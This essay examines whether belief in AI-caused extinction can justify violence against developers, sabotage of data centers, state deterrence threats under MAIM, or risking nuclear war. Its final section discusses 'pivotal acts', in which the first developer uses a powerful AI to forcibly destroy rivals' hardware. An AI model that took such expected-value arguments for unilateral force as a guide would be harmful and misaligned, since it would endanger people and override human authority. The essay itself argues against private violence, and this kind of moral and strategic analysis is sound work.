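Belief in extinction justifies violence only if the violence would prevent the extinction and people may do anything that would prevent it. Defenders of the Pauline principle deny the second assumption, so they can believe the prediction and condemn the attack without contradicting themselves. Augustine believed that the Priscillianists were losing their souls, and he still forbade Catholics to lie in order to find them. His refusal to allow the lie doesn't show that he doubted the existence of hell.

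Violence is not a good test of sincerity. Yudkowsky points out that many people in 1945 expected nuclear weapons to spread and eventually to be used. They spent years building an international system to limit the weapons, because that addressed the danger they feared, and did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they were worried.

### Whether violence would work

Yudkowsky's main answer to the critics is that individual violence could not prevent extinction, so nobody needs to ask whether preventing extinction would justify it. He says that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, the company's rivals would buy its chips, because Nvidia cannot make enough to meet demand. Somebody else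 would find any one researcher's secrets a few months later.

He compares the would-be attacker to a parent who thinks their child has terminal cancer and wonders how sure of the diagnosis they must be before killing puppies. No degree of certainty is enough, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. Mowshowitz quotes Soares making the same point: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

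One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the comparison is too easy. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on AI, and an attacker may think that removing him would gain time. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, allowing that cutting back AI research would delay extinction slightly.

That concession matters to anyone who goes strictly by expected value. One more day for 8 billion people comes to about 22 million years of life. If a killing had even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of delaying extinction by a day, it would gain about 2,200 years in expectation, which is more than the victim would lose. Anyone who rejects the killing on these terms has to show that it would do harm elsewhere. Suppose that a treaty has a 1% chance of preventing extinction, and that public revulsion at the killing lowers this chance to 0.999%. The expected loss is then 80,000 lives,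 or over three million years of life if each person has 40 years left. On these figures the killing does far more harm than good, but every input is a guess.

The evidence that violence damages a cause is fairly good but not conclusive. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns to overthrow governments or win territory between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. But these were mass movements, and most faced governments far harsher than California's. In 2021 Orazani and colleagues pooled laboratory experiments in which people read about protests. Reading about nonviolent protest made people more favorable to the cause, while reading about violent protest had no clear effect. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that violent movements that win later hide or excuse their violence,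 which would bias the historical record.

Some AI enthusiasts have dared safety advocates to bomb a data center if they mean what they say. Yudkowsky also argues that the enthusiasts would never do this if they thought violence would slow AI down. The warning to impressionable young people is sound, but the inference is weaker, because people also taunt their opponents for amusement.

His case against individual violence is strong on present facts, and he chose it because it would persuade even someone with no moral scruples. He writes that safety advocates may be good people with morals, but that some readers would find that answer unconvincing, whereas the argument that violence would not work is meant for everyone. But that argument depends on how many companies are competing, how easily they can replace people and how the public reacts, all of which could change. Whenever one of them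 did, a person with no other objection to murder would have to reconsider.

### Force that people can see coming

Some critics also accuse Yudkowsky of hypocrisy because he condemns a firebomb attack while proposing that states enforce a ban on superintelligence, with missiles if necessary. He replies that lawful force differs in kind from individual attacks. In a well-run state, he says, force comes from a short list of sources whose rules an ordinary person can learn, and anyone who follows the rules can avoid it. The rules may still be unjust, but people under an unjust law are better off if they know how to avoid being shot. He wants Altman to fear no force except that of his country, state, county and city.

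This account explains well why people fear a vigilante more than a tax inspector, but it does not by itself show that only a state may use force. A private group could announce that it would attack any company that trained a model above a published limit. Its violence would be predictable, and a company could avoid it by staying below the limit.

Yudkowsky's remark about the short list is part of the answer. If one private group may kill because of its forecast, so may groups with opposing forecasts. This objection holds whichever forecast is correct. Mowshowitz reports that some AI enthusiasts regard anyone who delays AI as a murderer, because AI might cure diseases, and that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said an investor had called for violence against him. About 60 million people die each year, so someone who expects AI to abolish most causes of death could claim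 that every year of delay kills tens of millions, and could use the expected-value formula to justify attacking safety campaigners.

A commenter on the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. He argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was violating. He added that states can themselves be lawless and capricious. The example shows that lawful force and force ordered by the government are not always the same. But it does little to justify a lone attacker, because Parliament was a public body that had existed for centuries, and its members debated before they raised an army.

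Preventive war raises the separate question of whether a state may use this kind of force against a country that has attacked nobody. Being able to predict the force does not settle the question, because a country can foresee a missile strike and still have done nothing to deserve it.

### Wrong even if it worked

Mowshowitz writes that the attack "would be immoral even if it were effective," and he allows no exceptions. He explains that people dwell on the practical argument against violence because it is not obvious, whereas nearly everyone already agrees with the moral one. He rejects the charge that making a practical argument amounts to confessing that one would kill if killing worked. A woman who tells her brother that he would be caught if he robbed a bank has not admitted that she would rob it if she could escape. Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that people should distrust their own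 reasoning when it leads them to conclude that a good end justifies a terrible means.

The moral claim does not depend on facts about chip supplies or public opinion. But Mowshowitz mostly asserts it, and a reader who thinks that 8 billion lives outweigh one will want a reason. He also makes an exception of sorts for the violence a state needs to enforce its laws, so he needs to explain why the police may use violence when a private citizen may not.

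In article 3 of question 64, Aquinas asks whether a private person may kill a sinner, and he answers that only rulers may execute wrongdoers. He compares the ruler to a surgeon, who may amputate because he has charge of the health of the whole body. In the same way, only those who have charge of the community may decide that someone must die for its sake.

Aquinas then answers objections that a modern attacker might raise. One is that a wicked man is like a wild beast, which anyone may kill. Aquinas replies that a beast differs from a human being by nature, so nobody needs a trial to recognize one. A wicked man looks like everyone else, so a public judgment must decide whether he is wicked and whether the common good requires his death. This reply applies well to AI developers, since competent people disagree sharply about whether the developers are doing anything wrong.

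Another objection is that private people deserve praise for serving the common good. Aquinas agrees that anyone may serve it in ways that harm nobody. But he says that when a service to the community would harm one of its members, the decision belongs to whoever has the authority to judge what a member must give up for the good of the whole. An attacker who believes that he is defending humanity therefore claims an authority that nobody gave him. The size of the benefit makes no difference, because the question is who may decide.

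One reader asked Yudkowsky what people should do when the law refuses to act. Medieval writers discussed the harder question of whether a subject could kill a tyrant. In *On Kingship*, Aquinas says that private persons may not do so on their own initiative and that the people should act through public authority. He warns that wicked men are more willing than good men to take such risks, so a general permission would endanger good rulers more than bad ones. In an early commentary, however, he seems to approve of killing a usurper who has seized power by force when nobody can appeal to a higher authority. This is the closest Aquinas comes to a private right to kill for the common good, and it concerns a man who rules by violence over people with no legal remedy. An AI executive does not rule anyone, and his opponents can still go to court, vote and lobby, even after a legislature has heard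 their case and declined to act.

The objection is stronger when the state has collapsed or companies have captured it completely. Even then, Aquinas would look for some body that could act for the community before allowing an individual to act alone.

### Whether developers are attackers

Aquinas lets a private person use force against an attacker, so the best defence for someone who attacks AI developers is to say that the developers are attacking everyone. Some campaigners have used language that suggests this. The website Garry's List quotes the protest group Stop AI as accusing OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". The site claims that the man accused of the April attack read such language and concluded that killing Altman was self-defence, although no court has established how he reasoned.

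If the phrase were literally true, a bystander could use force. But attempted murder requires an intention to kill. A company that trains a dangerous system hopes that it will be safe and profitable, so the most its critics can prove is recklessness. Mowshowitz asks campaigners to stop calling developers murderers, even if they believe the word is accurate. He does not object to saying that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die, because that is a statement about cause and effect. The difference matters morally as well as rhetorically, because an accusation of attempted murder suggests that an attack is already under way, whereas a warning of danger gives people a reason to seek a law.

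Self-defence in Aquinas's sense is a response to an assault, and a developer asleep at home is not assaulting anyone. The Church has been strict about this even when the future harm is certain. In 1665 Pope Alexander VII condemned the proposition that an innocent man may kill a false accuser, false witnesses or even the judge when an unjust sentence is certain and he has no other way to escape it. That man knows who will cause his death, and he will probably die soon, whereas someone who attacks a developer knows much less.

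Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher at Oxford, gives private defence a wider scope in *Killing in War* (2009). He says a person is liable to defensive killing, meaning that killing him would not wrong him, when he is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and killing him is a necessary and proportionate way to avert it. The person does not have to intend the harm or even be at fault. McMahan's best-known example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if she has no other way to survive, because the driver chose an activity he knew was slightly dangerous to others, so it is fairer for him to bear the harm.

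McMahan was not writing about AI, but a developer seems to meet the condition of responsibility more easily than the driver does. The risk from driving carefully is tiny, whereas some leading developers say the chance of catastrophe from AI is 10% or more. If responsibility were the only condition, the argument would be hard to rebut.

The argument that AI developers are liable to be killed fails the condition of necessity. For McMahan, a person is not liable to be killed when killing him would not avert the harm. If Yudkowsky is right that companies would replace any executive or researcher within months, killing one would avert nothing, so the victim would not be liable. McMahan also ties liability to the facts, so an attacker's sincere belief that a system is dangerous does not make its developer liable. If the system would never have hurt anyone, the developer was not liable and the attacker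 posed the unjust threat. McMahan's principles would then permit the developer's bodyguard to use force against the attacker.

Seth Lazar rejects the account of responsibility itself. In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010), he argued that it must set the bar for liability either too low or too high. If slight responsibility is enough, far too many people become liable. In the case of AI, they would include chip designers, electricity suppliers and everyone who pays for a chatbot subscription. If only serious responsibility is enough, many people who do pose threats are not liable, and a developer who honestly believes that his work is safe may be among them. McMahan can answer that small contributors are rarely liable in practice, since killing a subscriber would achieve nothing and would be out of proportion to his share of responsibility. But that answer makes the subscribers'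 protection depend on what their deaths would achieve.

Jonathan Quong denies that the careful driver is liable at all. In *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), he argues that people become liable when they act in a way that only makes sense if their victims lack the usual rights against harm. The driver has taken every reasonable precaution and so treats pedestrians as having those rights. On this view, a developer who investigated the danger honestly and found it negligible would not be liable either. A developer who believes his product has a 10% chance of killing everyone and builds it only to get rich could not claim the same defence.

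Thomson holds in *Self-Defense* that the pedestrian may kill even a blameless driver, because he will otherwise violate her right not to be killed. Her account is more permissive than McMahan's in that it does not require the driver to be responsible for the threat, but it depends on the car being about to hit someone. A training run that might produce a system that might later escape control is not comparable.

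Aquinas adds a restriction that none of these accounts contains. McMahan asks whether killing a person would wrong him, while Aquinas also asks who has the right to kill him. If a court has justly condemned a murderer to death, as Aquinas believed a court could, a passer-by who shoots the prisoner on the way to the scaffold still commits murder. So even if someone proved that a particular developer was gravely guilty, article 3 would forbid a private person to kill him, and worse forecasts would not weaken the prohibition. It would stop applying only if the developer began an actual attack, when anyone could defend the victims with no more force than necessary.

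### Why sabotage is not simply permitted

The accused man's lawyer called the attack on Altman's home "a property crime at best" and noted that nobody was injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). A court will decide what he did and what he intended. In general, though, a person who starts a fire at an occupied house puts the people inside at risk of death, and if they survive, it is only by luck. Claiming to have aimed only at a gate does not reduce the act to a property crime.

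An attack on machines in an empty building is a harder case, because Aquinas has no absolute ban on damaging property and makes an exception for urgent and evident need. This does not mean that anyone who fears AI may burn chips. Destroying them may still be wrong in nearly every case, and the person who wants to do it has to show that his case is an exception. A saboteur can hardly show this while he can still go to court or campaign for a law, and while companies elsewhere continue training.

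Aquinas's rule about authority applies to property too. In question 66 he says that nobody in human society may use coercion except through public authority, so a private person who takes another's goods by violence commits robbery. Someone who burns a data center to make a company stop its research is coercing the company, whereas a starving man who quietly takes a loaf is not trying to control the baker. A private person has no right to coerce the company, just as he has no right to pass a law against the research.

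Attacking machines without endangering people is also difficult. Guards may be inside, and firefighters will come. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists energy grids, data centers and research centers among the targets of anti-technology violence. Cutting the power to a data center might also cut it to homes and a hospital. A government that followed MIRI's draft treaty would at least have to try other measures first and explain what it was attacking. A lone saboteur usually depends on secrecy, so the people he endangers get no warning.

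None of this forbids peaceful resistance. Researchers can resign or refuse to work on a system, and employees can report a danger to the authorities. Protesters who sit outside a company's gate and wait for the police may break the law, but they do not threaten anyone's life. Mowshowitz's rule does forbid threats of violence, even from campaigners who never mean to carry them out.

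## Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Philosophers and bishops argued for much of the Cold War about whether a government may threaten to do what it would be wrong to do. Threatening looks like the easiest of the drastic measures to defend, because a threat that works hurts nobody, but some threats work only because the threatened act is terrible.

### From airstrikes to deterrence

Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME proposed more than airstrikes. In the extracts reproduced in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wants diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also says allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

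It is hard to dispute that extinction would be worse than nuclear war, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But this ranking compares disasters, not actions, and a person can think two murders are worse than one without thinking that he may commit one to prevent two. Yudkowsky's remark about running a risk does concern what governments should do, though running a risk of nuclear war differs from threatening to start one.

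*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy based on threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would begin covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centers, and might finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

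The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why anyone would want such a system. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike. With probability π, the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal and the state gains a prize worth *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. The state also loses *I* by striking, whatever the outcome. It breaks even when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, so the prize must be worth at least (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 10, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile when the prize exceeds about 22. With a 10% chance of success, the prize has to exceed 1,000, so near-certain retaliation makes waiting the sensible choice.

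On this model, nothing comparable restrains a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The winner would be too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. Holding back is not safe either, because if the winner lost control of its AI, the country that held back would be ruined too. MAIM is meant to supply the missing restraint.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that under nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to disable a project before it succeeds. This difference matters morally as well as strategically, because a president who destroys Soviet cities after Soviet missiles have landed saves almost nobody, but a government that carries out a threat against a data center may prevent what it feared.

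### Whether threats of sabotage would work

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which threatens to make a project fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the country suffer for attempting it. MIRI doubts that sabotage can make an AI project fail. If a training run is corrupted, developers can go back to an earlier saved version, and even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A government that believes its survival depends on superintelligence will accept a delay. MIRI concludes that an effective threat would probably have to include punishment, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI or even general war.

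That strategic criticism has an unwelcome moral consequence. Threats against machines are the easiest to justify but may be too weak to deter anyone, and a government that wants stronger threats will be tempted to threaten people.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He would prefer the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and to make their societies better able to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026),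 in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience.

Another objection, raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states cannot reliably observe each other's progress. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count aircraft or missiles, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win a war. Even a groundless fear of a first strike could make them quick to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better security would not necessarily help. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage without missiles, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of using them, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

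Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that a government terrified of a rival's superintelligence might attack even without a doctrine, and that agreed inspections and a known order of escalation would make a mistaken attack less likely. They also think *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, is unfair to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Their reply is partly convincing, particularly on inspections. But a doctrine can also make an attack easier to order, because it lets a frightened cabinet call the attack by a respectable name.

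Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews the debate and estimates probabilities for the case in which the United States is ahead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered, a 60% chance that it would then attack American AI development hard enough to delay it by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. His list of possible attacks includes frequent assassinations of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear explosions to wreck electronics across the country. A general threat to "maim" a project could therefore cover morally very different acts.

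### The case against a sincere threat

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez published the fullest version of the case against nuclear threats in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Western deterrence included a threat to kill Soviet civilians. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, reckoned that the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population would be enough.
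2. The threat was sincere.
3. Anyone who sincerely threatens an act has a conditional intention to do it, which is a settled intention to act if a stated condition comes about.
4. It is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do.
5. Intentionally killing innocent people is always wrong, so the deterrent was wrong too, however many wars it prevented.

Many people resist the third step because the leaders who made the threat desperately hoped never to carry it out. But suppose a man decides to poison his father if his father disinherits him. He hopes it will not come to that, and it does not, because his father leaves him everything. Nobody is hurt, but the man had still made up his mind to commit murder if he was disinherited. His decision was conditional because it applied only to those circumstances, but he had already settled what he would do in them.

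The fourth step depends on a view of choice like John Paul II's, in which choosing commits a person's will, whatever happens afterwards. Finnis and his colleagues accepted the conclusion that the West should give up its nuclear deterrent even if the Soviet Union kept its own, and they acknowledged that Soviet domination might follow. Someone who finds that conclusion unbearable has reason to re-examine the argument, but he still has to find the step that fails.

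### Kavka's paradoxes

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka had already attacked the fourth step in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He agreed that it is usually wrong to intend a wrong act, but thought this principle fails when someone forms the intention only to prevent the situation in which he would act on it. The intention itself has effects, because the enemy learns of it and holds back.

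Suppose that without a threat there is a 10% chance of an attack that kills 100 million people. A sincere threat lowers the chance to 1%, but if the attack still comes, the retaliation kills another 100 million. The expected number of deaths is 10 million without the threat and 2 million with it. Kavka concluded that in such a case it could be right to form the intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong.

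Kavka saw that this has strange consequences. Once the missiles have landed, a good and rational leader would have no reason to retaliate. He knows this in advance, so he cannot sincerely intend to do it. Kavka later illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before the time comes to drink, so you will have no reason to drink it, and it is hard to see how you could intend to. Kavka thought that a good leader who needs a deterrent intention might have to corrupt himself until he became someone who would kill millions for revenge, and that it could be right for him to do so.

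A leader could also hand the decision to a machine. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, and suggest that a weaker state that was losing ground might find automation appealing. Automation removes the risk that a leader will lose his nerve, but the people who build and switch on such a machine have chosen what it will do.

Defenders of the Pauline principle answer Kavka by denying that one can install an intention for its effects, like a burglar alarm. Suppose a policeman sincerely threatens to shoot a bomber's small daughter unless the bomber reveals where the bomb is. The bomber talks and the girl goes home. Kavka's reasoning would support the policeman if the threat was almost certain to work. Many people would still say that he wronged the girl, since he had decided to kill her if her father kept silent. Others would be too relieved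 to blame him. The example doesn't prove the fourth step, but it shows what a person has to accept to reject it.

Kavka's argument is also much less useful to a government that wants to deter AI development. It works best when a threat is so effective that nobody will have to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that rivals may have to carry out some sabotage, and they describe early attacks as a way to signal that a line has been crossed. On Delaney's figures, a Chinese government that began attacking would still face a 40% chance that the United States would not back down. A leader who forms a terrible intention at those odds has to expect that he may well act on it.

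### Bluffing and keeping quiet

A government could avoid the wrongful intention by bluffing: it could threaten to destroy a city while secretly resolving never to do so. This would be a lie, which Augustine would not have allowed even to save souls, though Aquinas would probably have counted a lie told to prevent a war among the less serious ones.

Finnis and his colleagues had a stronger objection, that a state's leader can hardly bluff alone. Officers have to stand ready to launch the missiles, and they will not be convincing unless they mean it. Even a president who is privately bluffing wants them to be willing to kill a city's inhabitants on his order, and he avoids the wrong intention himself only by having others form it. The same problem would arise in a military unit told to prepare attacks on an AI company's researchers.

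A bluff can also fail because the other side does not believe it. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American officials might mistake a serious threat for another empty one. A government whose bluff is called must decide quickly and under great pressure whether to back down or do what it had resolved never to do.

Silence is more promising. Aquinas allowed people to withhold the truth, and a government may decline to say what it would do. In the 1960s the American Methodist theologian Paul Ramsey argued that an enemy could never be sure that weapons aimed at military targets would not also hit cities, and that this uncertainty would deter him without anyone intending to attack a city. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar strategic point. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response,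 and no rival seems eager to test the limit.

However, silence is innocent only if the government has ruled out the wrongful act. A cabinet that is "keeping its options open" about bombing a residential district may not yet intend the bombing, but it is treating murder as something it can decide on later.

### What the Church has said about deterrence

Catholic teaching on nuclear threats has become stricter, though popes have seldom argued in terms of conditional intentions. In June 1982 John Paul II told a special session of the UN General Assembly that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided it was a step towards disarmament and not an end in itself.

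In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the American bishops gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", but also said that nobody may intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy for deterring nuclear war. The second position is very close to the fourth step of the argument by Finnis and his colleagues. The bishops could hold both positions only if the threat was against military targets. The Reagan administration assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. The bishops were not much reassured, because American planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow alone, and the bishops doubted that the civilian deaths could be proportionate.

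The French bishops took a different position later that year. They argued that threatening to use a weapon is not the same as using it, and that the threat is not obviously immoral whenever the use would be. This leaves more room for deterrence, but it requires separating what a government sincerely says it will do from what it intends.

In November 2017 Pope Francis said at a Vatican conference that the threat to use nuclear weapons, and even their possession, is "to be firmly condemned". His reasons included the risk of an accidental detonation. He went further than the argument of Finnis and his colleagues required, since a country might possess a weapon without intending to use it on anyone. He also withdrew John Paul II's tolerance of deterrence, or at least judged that its conditions no longer held. John Paul II had accepted deterrence as a stage on the way to disarmament, but 35 years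 later the nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals.

Pope Leo XIV continues in this direction in paragraph 194 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he calls it a "widespread yet erroneous belief" that security requires nuclear deterrence. He regrets that the major nuclear powers have not joined the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. But he does not say there whether a sincere threat is wrong in itself. That is a separate question from whether deterrence is necessary, since a general could think deterrence unnecessary but permissible, and Finnis could have rejected it even if he had thought it necessary.

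Two of Leo's other remarks are more useful for judging threats against AI projects. In paragraph 204 he says that the mentality of deterrence is more fragile than it was in the two-sided Cold War, because there are now so many armed groups and battlefields. In paragraph 225 he warns that when nobody knows who carried out a cyberattack, the victim may miscalculate or overreact. Hendrycks and Khoja think uncertainty about the attacker does not weaken MAIM, since a state that expects sabotage will be deterred whoever is responsible. That may be true of the threat, but once an attack has happened, a government that guesses wrongly may retaliate against people who had nothing to do with it.

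### Threats against machines and threats against people

Writers on nuclear weapons discussed the argument about conditional intention without AI projects in mind, but it applies to any sincere threat. A threat to destroy machines is wrong only if carrying it out would be wrong. If a strike on an empty data center would be justified, announcing it in advance is not wrong either, and the warning gives the other side a chance to stop.

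The government must threaten only what it would be morally permitted to do. Suppose it would be entitled to strike first only if it had clear proof of a grave danger. A promise to bomb every site that crosses a fixed technical limit would then commit it to some strikes it would have no right to carry out. It could instead say that it will strike if it has such proof and nothing else has worked. That threat sounds weaker, but it is honest, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a deterrent can leave some things vague.

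Their main example of a red line is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI points out that the speed-up from AI assistance increases gradually, so a rival can approach the line with no obvious moment of crossing it. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably visible already. A government that has promised to strike if a rival crosses this line may therefore end up arguing about whether the rival already has, which would make it hard to judge whether the evidence is clear.

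The purpose of the threat also matters. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a state might threaten sabotage because it fears that a rival will lose control of its AI or gain an advantage. If a state makes the threat to preserve its own lead while training the same kind of system, it cannot justify the threat as a way to prevent extinction.

Some practical choices make it easier to confine a threat to machines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centers kept away from cities. Delaney lists the same measure for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, and suggests they should also not want AI companies to adopt the strongest cybersecurity. A rival that can stop a training run with a computer virus has less reason to send missiles. This reasoning is sound, though deliberately leaving a dangerous system open to hackers has obvious drawbacks.

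Threats to kill populations are prohibited. A government that sincerely says it will bomb a city unless its rival shuts down an AI project conditionally intends to murder the inhabitants. Avoiding extinction is a far better purpose than most governments have had for such threats, but it does not change the object of the act. A sincere threat to assassinate researchers who are not attacking anyone is wrong for the same reason.

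The phrase "targets unrelated to AI" is too vague to judge. It could cover a naval base, which is a military target, or a residential district, which is not. Even attacking the naval base would require a right to go to war. High-altitude nuclear explosions are harder to classify, because the attacker aims at electronics and may not need anyone to die. But a blackout across the continental United States would shut down hospitals, water pumps and food supplies for people who have nothing to do with AI. Even if their deaths were unintended, it is very hard to see how they could be proportionate.

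### Accepting a risk of nuclear war

Yudkowsky's willingness to run some risk of nuclear war fits neither description. Suppose a coalition bombs a data center in a nuclear-armed country with conventional missiles, knowing that the country might respond with nuclear weapons. The coalition does not intend that response, since it would be glad if the other government only protested, and a nuclear war would not help it stop the training run. The possible deaths are a foreseen side effect, so double effect applies, and the coalition needs a proportionate reason to risk them.

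That is a demanding test when the possible harm is so large. Suppose the strike has a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people, or 20 million expected deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, it would have to lower the probability of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. If the project has a 2% chance of killing everyone, the strike must remove an eighth of that danger. If the chance is 19%, as it would be for someone who shares Yudkowsky's outlook and thinks the project has a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the strike need remove only a little over 1% of it. Whether the reason is proportionate also depends on who bears the risk. Billions of people in countries that took no part in the decision would benefit if the strike prevented extinction, but the coalition would be imposing the risk of nuclear war on them without asking.

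The other government would choose to launch its own weapons, so the coalition would not have killed the victims in the way it kills technicians with its missiles. But the coalition would still bear some responsibility for the danger, because anyone who bombs a nuclear power knows it might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A government can also raise the risk of war on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state lets a crisis become harder to control so that its opponent will give way out of fear. The plan depends on the danger to the population, so that danger is not a side effect. The state still does not intend anyone's death, so the argument about conditional intention does not straightforwardly show that the threat is wrong. Quinn's version of double effect comes closer to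 showing this, since the state exposes millions of people to death in order to use their peril against their rulers.

A coalition carrying out Yudkowsky's proposal could either accept the risk of war or use that risk to coerce. It accepts the risk if it announces that the danger of war will not stop it from enforcing a treaty. If it puts its nuclear forces on alert to frighten a country into closing a data center, it is using the risk to coerce, and it can no longer say it merely foresaw the danger to civilians.

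## Pivotal acts and building the dangerous system first

A government that threatens its rivals still needs them to give in. Some people who fear AI have imagined a plan that doesn't need anyone's agreement, in which the first developer with a powerful and obedient AI uses it to stop everyone else from building one.

### Burning all the GPUs

*Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, reserves the term for actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry uses a deck of cards to show how demanding this is. Someone deals until an ace turns up. A red ace stands for a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace for one that ends in catastrophe. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is welcome but not pivotal, while one that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal.

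This definition does not require an attack. In one of the entry's examples, an AI copies the minds of fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them centuries to work out how to make AI safe. But people usually use the term more narrowly, to mean an act that stops every rival project.

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that such an act was necessary. He expected that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Building a weak, harmless system does not help, because somebody else will soon build a strong one. The first developer with a strong AI therefore has to use it to stop the rest. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which companies train AI, with microscopic machines that would hunt them down. He said he did not advocate this, and described it as a mild overestimate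 of how much power the real act would need. He thought that every such act he knew of lay outside the range of acceptable public opinion.

He set a low standard for safety, writing that he would accept an AI that completed such a task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He wanted to show how far developers were from building an AI that would leave any survivors, and was not proposing to kill anyone. Still, the remark shows how large a risk of mass death the expected-value defence of a pivotal act can justify.

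Suppose a pivotal act has a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise removes the danger completely. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 95%, the act lowers it by 45 percentage points, saving 3.6 billion lives in expectation. For someone who accepts the median researcher's 5%, the act raises the risk by 45 points. These two people might still agree on how much a missile strike would reduce the danger, but they cannot agree about the pivotal act, because it carries its own risk of extinction, and taking that risk makes sense only if doing nothing is worse.

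### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who also fears extinction, criticized the idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with a safe AI should forcibly shut down its competitors, and others who joked about it in ways that left unclear whether they meant it. He wrote that this might involve hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, generating media campaigns to get them closed by law, or displaying some frightening power and telling them to stop "or else".

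Critch accepts that AI could cause extinction, and that if other projects continue, one of them will probably cause it. He denies that the first developer must therefore stop the others itself. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities long before it has an AI that powerful. It can show them to influential people who had not believed in the danger, and those people can help regulate the whole industry. The argument for a pivotal act leaves this out because it assumes that one company has to do all the work.

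His other objections concern the harm the plan would do before anyone carried it out. A company that means to attack its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it, and as it grows its staff will start to distrust one another. If they obtain a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. Employees who leave will take the secret with them, and competitors who learn of it will fear for their own safety and race harder and less carefully.

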